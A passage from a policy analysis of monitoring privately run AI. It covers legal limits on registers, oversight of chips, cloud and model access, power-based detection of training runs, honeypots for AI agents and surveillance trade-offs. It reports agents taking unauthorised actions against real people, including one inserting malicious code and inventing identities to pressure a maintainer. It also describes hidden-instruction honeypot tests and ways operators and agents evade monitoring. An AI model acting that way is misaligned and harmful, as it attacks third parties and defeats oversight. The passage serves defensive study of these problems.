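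If publishing weights is speech, a licensing law would be harder to defend in court than a registration law. A regulator that could refuse permission because a model seemed dangerous would need clear criteria, a deadline and prompt court review. New York's register may avoid this problem because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a model is dangerous, but that also makes it a weak safety measure.

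A court could apply the test from Junger even to a simple filing duty if it burdened speech. The government would have to show that the register reduced a real harm, and an opponent could respond with figures like those in the invented example. A state could more easily justify its register by pointing to accidents than by promising to catch criminals.

The legal protection for someone who only runs a model in private is even less clear. The judges in *Bernstein* suggested that controls on encryption might affect privacy and the right to speak anonymously, but they did not rule on either. A register of people who use AI to write might raise similar concerns, particularly if it recorded what they wrote.

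### Data protection in Europe

European law would restrict the register itself, whether or not weights count as speech. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an authority needs a legal basis for collecting people's details, and may collect only what it needs for a stated purpose. A national law that creates such a basis must also be proportionate to its aim. A government would therefore have to justify collecting the names of almost 600,000 harmless people to get the names of five malicious ones. Collecting details to send safety warnings might be easier to justify, but the government might then need only an email address.

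Two European rulings suggest limits on what records the law may compel companies to keep. In Digital Rights Ireland (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep records of almost everyone's communications, including those of people with no link to serious crime. In Breyer v. Germany (2020), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a German law that made phone companies record the identity of people who bought prepaid SIM cards. Those records contained names, addresses and similar details, but not whom people had called.

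A list of people and the models they run would look more like the German register, but it would reveal very little about misuse. To detect misuse, an authority would need records of what people asked their models to do, and a general duty to keep those records would be much harder to defend in a European court.

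## Can monitoring move to chips, cloud providers and suppliers?

Even someone who runs AI in private depends on businesses. A manufacturer made the chips, and a developer published the model, usually through a website. Many users also rent computing power or pay for access to a closed model, and a few order laboratory materials. These businesses are far fewer than the users and much easier to find, so a government could oversee them instead, by requiring them to keep records, check their customers or refuse some orders.

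Most of the proposals start with computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs are hard to conceal, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and computing power can be measured, unlike an idea for a better algorithm. These are good reasons for monitoring data centres, but nobody measures the computation done on home computers, even though it is measurable too.

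### Chips

The seller of a large batch of AI chips knows who bought it. The American government often knows who buys exported chips too, because many of these sales need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). In January 2026 BIS began to allow some sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip. The Chinese buyer must have export compliance procedures that include customer screening (BIS, 2026). Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the buyer must also keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

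Licensing produces detailed records. Documents that a congressional committee released in November show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None of the chips had shipped by then.

But a sales record is accurate only until the buyer resells or moves the chips. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026. Senator Mike Rounds's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million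 each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

A location check would let a government follow a chip after its sale. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a version in which servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key, which shows that the answer came from that chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so

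greatest possible distance = 200,000 km per second × reply time ÷ 2.

A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. But anyone who extracts the key from the chip can answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think that chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method. Inspectors could instead visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which requires permission to enter but no new technology.

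Congress is close to requiring companies to monitor exported AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given companies six months to add location checks to export-controlled chips and required exporters to report any diversion or tampering, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records that a House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to none in March 2026. By early December the bill was not yet law, but leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that this version would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

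In the week of the agreement on the defence bill, Nvidia said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt software that can report the chips' locations for government audits. An industry group it belongs to had previously called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A second bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports. The Senate has passed it, but the House had not when Mangalorean reported the Senate vote.

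All these measures are meant to keep chips out of certain countries. Even if they worked perfectly, the government would know that a chip was in Malaysia and not in China, but not whether it was training a model, answering customers' questions or writing phishing emails. Scher and Thiergart would also limit tracking to chips classed as AI chips, and perhaps leave out sites with only a few of them. Otherwise, the system would have to track an enormous number of ordinary computers.

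### Cloud providers

Someone who needs more computing power than they own can rent it from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services. The provider has the customer's payment details and knows which chips the customer used and for how long. A know-your-customer rule would require the provider to verify the customer's identity. For large customers, the rule could also cover who owns the company and what the work is for.

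Providers could use their billing records to find large training runs without reading anyone's data. In a proposal by Egan and Heim that Ansari describes, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold. Suppose a rented H100 chip sustains 5 × 10^14 operations a second, half its peak speed. Reaching the American threshold of 10^26 operations would then take about 56 million chip-hours, and a warning set at 1% of the threshold would come after about 560,000. The small firm's fine-tuning run, at 1.8 × 10^19 operations, would take only 10 chip-hours, so a provider looking for unusually large jobs would have no reason to notice it.

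In January 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a general know-your-customer rule for the cloud. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule was meant to stop foreigners from using American cloud services for cyberattacks, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce Publishes Proposed Rule* (Rapa and Evans, 2024). Providers would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for such attacks.

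The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the aim but objected to the method. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for proof, including Americans. It would have to keep each foreign customer's address, phone number, payment details and internet addresses, along with the time of every visit. CDT's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* also argues that the Stored Communications Act forbids providers to hand over some of this information without a subpoena or similar order.

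The proposal seems to have gone no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which draws on a copy of the text from March 2025. This weakens one of Ansari's arguments, which treats the identity checks in President Biden's 2023 order as a working precedent for know-your-customer rules. Without an implementing rule in force, the order provides little evidence of how well the checks would work.

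In November 2026 the government introduced customer checks by another route, through its export controls. Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced American chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another restricted country.

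The rule applies to a supplier that "knows" of a prohibited use, so suppliers have to check customers. They must obtain and keep records of the data centre's own customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers intermediaries, so Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises suppliers and operators that they may need to check their customers' customers.

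Its legal basis may be open to challenge. BIS now maintains that renting out chips in this way has been illegal since 2023, but it earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to control rented computing. The bill has passed the House but is not law. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats BIS's current position with open disbelief.

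The rule applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. TechCrunch calculated that this is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At half their peak speed, 750 H100s perform 3.75 × 10^17 operations a second. The table shows what a restricted company could train while staying at the threshold.

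| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-billion-weight model from the earlier example | 2.7 × 10^24 | 83 days |
| A model at the EU's notification threshold | 10^25 | 10 months |
| A model at the American states' threshold | 10^26 | 8.5 years |

The rule makes it hard for a restricted company to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but the company could still train a capable small model in under three months without needing a licence, then publish the weights for anyone to use. The rule sets no limit on customers from other countries, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters and not on what it does. It therefore doesn't cover, for example, a fraudster in Ohio who rents one chip for an afternoon.

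Cloud checks still have some value against misuse of open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues recommend cloud governance partly because a small model can approach the ability of a larger one when given more computing power to run. People who want that power, or want to run a model too big for their own machine, often have to rent hardware. Renting leaves a name and billing records, which investigators can use later even if the provider noticed nothing unusual.

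### How well outsiders can monitor a data centre

Customer checks reveal who is using the chips, but to learn what the chips are doing, an authority must either rely on what the operator reports or have a way to measure it. Ansari rates 20 methods of monitoring or controlling hardware by how close they are to use. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering work but no new science. The table gives the ratings for five monitoring methods.

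| Method | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Usable now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
| Software that sorts AI training from other work | Usable now if the operator cooperates; otherwise near-term | Little testing against operators who disguise their work |
| Know-your-customer checks | Near-term | A customer whom one provider refuses can try another |
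| Metering a site's electricity | Usable now for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI | Climate models and other heavy computing look similar |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development | No working prototype |

Counting operations on the chip would be the most direct method. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its arithmetic, but engineers designed them to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's software can access them. One proposal would instead build about 10,000 small security blocks into each chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is a bigger obstacle than space. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. A government that started today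 would have to wait until 2032 at the earliest, and older chips would still work then.

An electricity meter could be ready much sooner. In April 2026, Ansari noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. That October, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reported a false-alarm rate, but only for simulated data centres.

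Their method detects large training runs by a regular beat in a site's power use. During training, the chips calculate together, which takes a lot of power, and then exchange results, which takes less. They repeat this about once a second. Answering users' questions produces no steady beat, because requests arrive and finish at different times. The training beat drifts because every chip has to wait for the slowest one, so a test for one fixed frequency can't follow it. Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. It divides the recording into short stretches, measures how strong each frequency is in each stretch, and finds the most likely sequence of frequencies for a beat that changes only gradually.

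One study used artificial power readings to test whether a site's electricity use reveals if it is mainly training AI models or answering questions. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs and raised a false alarm on 1% of the readings from sites that were mainly answering questions. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, and it can sit outside the building's computers, so an inspector doesn't have to trust the operator's equipment.

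A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, because each recording lasts five minutes and a day contains 288 of them. By combining recordings over a full day, Kimpson and colleagues could lower the rate to 0.1% per run and still catch at least 87% of runs whose operators used the best disguise the researchers tested. In small experiments, training with that disguise took about two to four times as much computing.

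The main reason for caution is that all the power readings came from a mathematical model. Kimpson and colleagues chose the strength of several signals, though they tried to make the benign workload noisy enough to be a hard test. Real sites may contain equipment that nobody thought to simulate, and other computing whose power use has a similar rhythm would cause false alarms. Measurements closer to the chip have given comparable results. Kimpson and colleagues cite one study that used a fast probe on a chip's power cables and separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, and another that used the chip's own readings and reached 98.2%. The second method's accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest workloads when the operator disguised them.

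The simulation treats small AI jobs as background. The main job uses 90% of the power available for AI work, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. These small jobs run at both innocent and guilty sites, and the method is designed to ignore them. It is even less suited to detecting a single gaming card, because a card working alone doesn't stop to exchange results with other chips.

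Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, place power meters within a larger scheme for checking whether countries keep their promises about AI. They describe six layers of verification, three of them technical:

- security features inside AI chips, which could record what the chips do;
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with what the operator has declared;
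- sensors such as power meters, combined with trusted computers that repeat some of the declared work to check it;
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- spying by national intelligence agencies.

Each layer is supposed to work on its own, so a country would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every practical problem they identified, but they expect operators could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The layers that rely on people could start almost immediately, but it is uncertain how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

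The scheme covers work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. Baker and colleagues set this limit partly to avoid intruding on smaller activities, and the human layers would be far less effective below it anyway. A secret training run at a large company needs engineers, managers and electricians, any of whom might reveal it, whereas someone who works alone has no colleagues to interview.

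Operators may try to hide work or split it among several sites, which is easier if small sites go unmonitored. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart warn that governments might have to watch data centres with around 5,000 chips, which are fairly small by the standards of a treaty between great powers. American officials have set thresholds at a similar scale. A draft export rule that the Commerce Department withdrew in March 2026 would have given quick approval to shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*.

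### Sites that host model weights

Most people who run an open-weight model download it from a site such as Hugging Face or GitHub, so these sites have more direct contact with home users than chip factories do. The sites can record downloads, remove models, and require people to log in or accept conditions before downloading. They could also use existing records to warn account holders who had downloaded a faulty model, which is much of what a government register would do to prevent accidents.

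The law requires little of these sites. None of the three American state laws makes them check who downloads a model. In the EU, the Digital Services Act makes hosting services provide a way to report illegal content, but a model's weights are seldom illegal in themselves. In January 2025, the United States issued an export control on model weights that companies keep private (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). In May, BIS announced that it would not enforce the control (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025), and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the framework it belonged to. Even if enforced, the control would not have affected models that anyone can download.

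Lawmakers could require sites to verify the identity of everyone who downloads a capable model, but those checks would miss anyone who got a copy from somebody else.

Publishing only part of a model doesn't solve the problem either. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how Microsoft researchers, worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive answers, released the model without the last piece of code it needed to write text. The file was useless to people who couldn't find a replacement for that code, but those who found one online had the whole chatbot. No partial release would have allowed only the good uses.

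Hosting sites are therefore most useful before a model has spread. A site that checks new uploads can refuse a model fine-tuned for fraud, and most casual users will never see it. These checks are less useful for general-purpose models, because nobody can identify their harmful uses by inspecting the file. A site can also recognise exact copies of a model it has removed, but further fine-tuning changes the file so that it no longer matches.

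### Companies that sell access to their models

A developer that keeps its weights private and answers requests over the internet has far more control. Shevlane calls this structured access and compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Customers can use the model without getting what they would need to copy or alter it. The developer can set rules about who may use it and for what, and can withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, available only to approved users. Google similarly limited who could use a face-recognition service, which recognized only a fixed set of celebrities.

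Providers can use tiered access for abilities that have both good and bad uses. The public gets a version that refuses certain requests, and customers who have proved their identity and their need for it get a more capable one. Security researchers have to find weaknesses in software to repair them, and virologists have to ask questions that would look alarming from a stranger. If the model refused these requests from everyone, defenders would lose a useful tool. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its models through its API.

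Of the five control points, this one gives the best view of misuse, because the company can link a suspicious request to an account, a payment and the account's other requests. However, a patient criminal can make each request look innocent, and the account holder's identity is weak evidence of who is using the account. Identity checks also take some privacy from honest users and can exclude independent researchers who have no employer to vouch for them.

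The checks are mostly voluntary. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to verify their customers' identities or to offer dangerous capabilities in access tiers. But New York requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company wrote access tiers into its framework and then ignored them, the state could arguably penalise it, though the company could avoid that risk by promising less in the framework.

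One objection to structured access is that it lets a few companies decide who may use an important technology. Shevlane accepts the concern but replies that developers need not make the decisions themselves, since governments could regulate access or developers could hand the choice to an outside body. This is a reasonable answer to who should decide, but whoever decides would still have to refuse some people, who would then have an incentive to look for the technology elsewhere.

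Attackers can increasingly find what they want elsewhere. Restricting a closed model's cyber abilities delays them only until open-weight models catch up, which takes several months by the estimates given earlier. The company also can't tell when a customer it refused has switched to a downloaded model.

### DNA synthesis and other physical supplies

Companies that sell physical inputs are in a different position, because a model can't copy what they sell. DNA synthesis is the best-developed case. A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence, as a string of letters, to a company that makes the molecule and mails it back. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines and study disease, but some sequences could help someone build a dangerous virus.

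Before making anything, a DNA company that screens its orders compares the sequence with those of listed pathogens and toxins and checks whether the customer is a real institution with a plausible need. If the sequence matches, an expert may review the order, ask the customer what it is for, and fill it if the buyer is, for example, a university vaccine laboratory. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the company can refuse the order and tell the police. A DNA company can see from the order itself that something is wrong, unlike pharmacies that logged pseudoephedrine sales, which saw only legal purchases of an ordinary medicine.

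American screening rules have been weaker than the risk might suggest. A federal framework issued in 2024 required researchers, as a condition of federal funding, to buy only from suppliers that screen, but suppliers with no such customers could ignore it. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed without a new version, which left even federally funded laboratories without a settled standard. Many of the large suppliers screen anyway, under their industry group's code. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring screening by law in the EU.

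Under a voluntary system, a buyer with bad intentions will look for a company that doesn't ask questions. Companies that do ask also have to pay for experts and lose impatient customers, which puts them at a disadvantage to less careful competitors. A legal duty would remove that disadvantage among companies in the same country, but not against competitors abroad.

Even complete screening can find only sequences that somebody has recognised as dangerous, and a buyer may try to disguise or divide an order. Screening also does not cover people who already have a sample of the organism. Machines that make DNA are becoming available to ordinary laboratories, which could then stop ordering from companies. Shevlane mentions proposals to build locks into these machines that block certain sequences. This would move the point of control from the company that makes the DNA to the company that makes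 the machine.

A company that screens orders doesn't need to know whether a customer designed an experiment with a frontier model, a laptop or a textbook, so cheaper or better-hidden models don't make the order any harder to see. Such models could lead more people to try, and perhaps help some of them write a more convincing explanation, but the customer still has to order a physical object from a supplier. The same approach could work for some hazardous chemicals and specialised equipment. It has no obvious equivalent for fraud, where the inputs are email accounts and phone numbers that people need for everyday life.

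### The home user and the five control points

Suppose someone buys a gaming card in a shop, downloads a model with 27 billion weights and runs it at home without an internet connection. The shop's record of the sale would look much like its records for customers who bought the card to play games. The Chip Security Act would not change this for an American buyer, since its tracking requirement applies to advanced chips sent abroad. Even if the card reported its location, that would show only that it was in somebody's house.

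No cloud provider is involved, so there is no customer to identify and no bill. The power-monitoring method is designed for a large site with many chips working in step, and the six layers of verification apply only to thousands of chips or more. The site that hosts the file may have a record of the download among a great many others, but it has no record of the person if they got the file from a friend. A company that sells access to a closed model doesn't receive the requests, although it might notice if the person had first asked the company's model the same questions.

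If the person now uses the model to write phishing emails, clone a voice or get advice on a crime that needs only household goods, nobody at any of the five points would notice. If they rent a server to run a larger model, the cloud provider would have a name and a payment, but probably no reason for suspicion. Only the DNA company is in a good position to notice a problem in time to prevent harm. It could do so only if the plan required a listed sequence, the person tried to order it, and the company was one of those that screen orders.

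## What can be done about use that nobody can see?

A person could run a model for years without anyone else knowing, but using it for fraud or a break-in would leave a victim. An authority that can't find the people who run models can therefore still look for the harm that a few of them do. It doesn't need a register for this, and it can leave harmless users alone, but it usually learns of the harm only afterwards.

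### Reports of harm

Victims' reports show which crimes are growing and what they cost. Puri cites FBI figures that put losses from business email scams at $2.9 billion in 2023. That total includes scams that involved no AI, and someone who falls for a convincing email rarely learns whether AI wrote it. Researchers can ask about AI directly in surveys, but surveys have other faults. In a survey by McAfee, which sells security software, 25% of American adults said they had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Several of them could have been referring to the same victim.

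A target can sometimes stop an attack without knowing that AI is behind it. AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the internet against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer spotted the code and refused. AISI could catalogue 19 such actions because it had run the tests, whereas the maintainer could have noticed only those aimed at that project.

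Incident databases collect cases like this, so that one hospital can learn from an attack on another. They are much less useful for measuring how common an attack is. If reports rise from 100 to 200, there may be twice as many attacks, or the same number with twice as many victims reporting them. The reporting duties in the American state laws won't resolve this uncertainty for small models, because they cover only incidents involving frontier models.

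AI companies also publish reports on the misuse of their own services. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 organisations, and believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. AI agents did 80% to 90% of the work, according to a study led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon et al., 2026). The victims could not have worked out that percentage, because it depends on records of what the attackers told the agents to do.

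But a company sees only what happens on its own service. In an attack on the Mexican government and water utilities, which researchers discovered in February 2026, the attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's models, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI saw the whole attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues therefore propose a common format for security alerts and an international exchange where AI companies and cloud providers would share what they know. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private computer would not appear in any of these companies' records.

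Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports, and so can outside investigators if the company lets them in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three investigators, two of them from METR, which tests AI models, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to understand why its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Somebody who works alone has no colleagues to speak up, but many crimes involve several people. A telephone fraud may need callers and people to receive the money, and any of them might go to the police.

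### Decoys for AI agents

Defenders can also set up honeypots, which are fake servers, files or accounts that look valuable but have no legitimate users. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect honeypots to produce almost no false alarms, because honest people have no reason to touch them. Honeypots date back to at least 1986, when Clifford Stoll used one to track a West German hacker who had broken into Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

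Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, adapted the idea to AI agents for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. They set up a server that looked easy to break into and added two tests. The first was an instruction hidden in the text that the server displayed. A language model may follow it, whereas an ordinary hacking program ignores it and a human is unlikely to do something so odd. The second measured response time, because a model replies much faster than a person.

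By December 2025 the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had counted 16,629,593 attempts to engage with the server. Fourteen passed the first test and three passed both. Mittelsteadt and colleagues report that by early 2026 the total had passed 21 million, with the other two numbers unchanged. At that total, the 14 amount to one possible AI agent in every 1.5 million attempts. The dashboard lists only seven internet addresses for the 14, so there may have been fewer than 14 attackers.

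This suggests that fully autonomous agents were rare among attackers who scan the internet for easy targets. The figures are weak evidence about skilled attackers, who would probably not bother with such a server, or about people who use AI for only part of an attack. They also predate the jump in models' hacking ability in April 2026. Developers increasingly train models to ignore instructions hidden in text, so the first test will miss more agents over time.

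Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, designed decoys that offer something an attacker wants, such as login details, but first require the agent to do some work that reveals how it behaves. The decoys don't depend on tricking the agent into obeying. For example, a fake service for updating software asks for a written explanation of the change. Models differ in their wording and in the details they include, so the defender can compare the text with samples from known models.

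Pasquini and colleagues measure how well such a requirement separates two models by how little their responses overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one model starts its explanation with "Summary" 90% of the time and "Overview" 10% of the time, while another does so 30% and 70% of the time. The separation is then

(|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) ÷ 2 = 0.6.

If the two models were equally likely to be the attacker, a defender who saw only that first word would guess correctly 80% of the time. A longer text contains many such clues.

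The decoys also ask the agent to name its model, and the defender relies on the writing only if the agent gives no believable answer. Using both kinds of evidence, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right model out of 15 at least 90% of the time. They also identified the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, in 92% of runs with four candidates. When they told six models to give false names, the names became unreliable, but the writing still helped identify the models.

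These were the researchers' own agents, and real attackers may behave differently. If an agent doesn't name itself, the method matches it to the closest model it has samples of, so it could misidentify a privately fine-tuned model. Attackers can also learn to avoid decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite a hacking agent that recognised open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed the telltale signs, and 19% of the time when they didn't.

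Still, this method works when somebody runs the model at home, because the defender collects the evidence at the target. It can't identify the attacker, since thousands of people may have downloaded the same model. But it could show how often attackers use small open-weight models, which is seldom clear from reports of attacks.

### Recognising AI-made material

Most fraud victims see a picture, read a message or hear a voice, rather than deal with an agent breaking into a server. In a study of 3 December listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), Emberson and Das found that American adults identified AI-generated images from recent models only 54% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. For images from early versions of Midjourney, an image generator, the figure was about 71%.

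An earlier result falls between the two. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, more than 12,500 players of an online quiz made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. They did best with portraits of people and worst with landscapes, so the choice of pictures may explain part of the difference between studies. People do little better with sound. Puri cites a study in which listeners detected synthetic speech about 60% of the time, although the models that made it were tiny by current standards.

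People may not realise how bad they are at spotting AI-generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that they remember the fakes they caught and often never find out about the ones that fooled them.

Software can help identify AI output in two ways. The first is to check for a watermark, a hidden pattern that a developer can add to everything its model produces and that a matching program recognises. Finding Google's watermark in a message is good evidence that a Google model wrote it. A message with no watermark could have come from a person or from one of the many models that don't add one, and a fraudster can choose such a model. The second way is to look for traces that a model leaves by accident. This needs no cooperation from the developer, but the traces change as models improve.

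Even a perfect detector would show only that AI made something, not that it is fraudulent. Puri points out that the script for a telephone scam can closely resemble one for honest telemarketing. As more businesses use AI to write letters and answer calls, the use of AI will become weaker evidence of fraud.

### False alarms

Detectors also make mistakes, and these matter most when the thing they look for is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000,000 accounts and criminals control 100 of them. Its detector catches 99% of the criminals' accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will then flag

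100 × 0.99 = 99 harmful accounts and
9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999 harmless ones.

Only about one in 1,000 flagged accounts is harmful, even though the detector is right 99% of the time. At ten minutes each, one employee would need more than eight years of full-time work to review every flagged account.

A second check can make the list manageable. The table's figures depend on each further check being as accurate as the first and making mistakes unrelated to those of earlier checks.

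| Checks that flagged the account | Harmful accounts | Harmless accounts | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |
| Two | 98 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Three | 97 | 10 | 91% |

The improvement depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose half of the harmless accounts flagged by the first check belong to security researchers who paste malicious code into their questions. If the second check also looks for malicious code, it will flag them again. About 50,500 harmless accounts would then remain flagged after two checks, instead of 1,000. A bank's record of suspicious payments would be a better second check because it draws on different evidence, and this is the best argument for pooling information between companies. Pooling is also the most intrusive part of the idea, since somebody has to connect a person's questions to their bank account.

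How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each one leads to. 100,000 false alarms are a nuisance if the company only asks each account holder to confirm a phone number, but a disaster if the police search a home each time. Honeypots largely avoid the problem because they have no honest users to flag.

### Watching everyone

All these methods depend on the user doing something that reaches another person or computer. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that honeypots can't detect AI that operates entirely offline. This may be tolerable for fraud, because the police can learn from the first victims and protect others, but it would be intolerable if the first visible sign were a catastrophe.

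In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. A government could try to keep the method secret, but other scientists would rediscover it. The government could not remove all the glass and metal. It could threaten severe punishment, but some people would destroy a city even if they would suffer greatly for it. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million.

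Reducing their number would help surprisingly little. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation, so suppose that any number from 1 to 10 is as likely as 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000, and so on. Halving the 8,000 would then reduce the risk by only

log 2 ÷ log 8,000 = 8%.

Bostrom suggests 5% or 10% on similar reasoning. He concludes that only policing that can stop almost every attempt in advance would protect such a world. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around their neck. Software examines the recordings as they arrive, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global output.

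Bostrom considers it an open question whether such a technology will ever appear, and he explicitly leaves aside almost all the disadvantages of surveillance. His argument is therefore one consideration in favour of surveillance, not a recommendation to build it. Critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* opposes the idea, and its author conceded in a discussion of the essay that some of its wording had been careless on this point.

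Bostrom's system has very serious disadvantages. A government that could see anyone preparing a crime could also see anyone preparing a protest, an election campaign or a newspaper article about corruption. The system includes checks on the officers who watch the recordings, but a government that wanted to abuse the system would control the people who do the checking, and its opponents could hardly organise without being overheard. Governments have abused surveillance many times, whereas the weapon in the thought experiment doesn't exist. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) also doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance.

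The system might not work. If its software caught 99% of 8,000 would-be mass murderers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag 80 million innocent people and miss 80 would-be murderers. The officers could clear most of the innocent people by looking at the recordings, but they would never look at the 80 people the software missed, each of whom could destroy a city in Bostrom's example.

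*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) applies the idea to AI and urges developers to consider whether small, easily hidden models could help create such a world. The laboratory trial described earlier gives no sign that these models have done so yet, but it offers limited reassurance about newer models.

### Preparing for abilities that spread

A less drastic response is to accept that people will get these abilities and make them less harmful. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, define adaptation as reducing the harm to expect when a given ability has spread to a given extent. They argue that controlling who develops and obtains AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it also obstructs beneficial uses. One can divide the expected harm into three parts:

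expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

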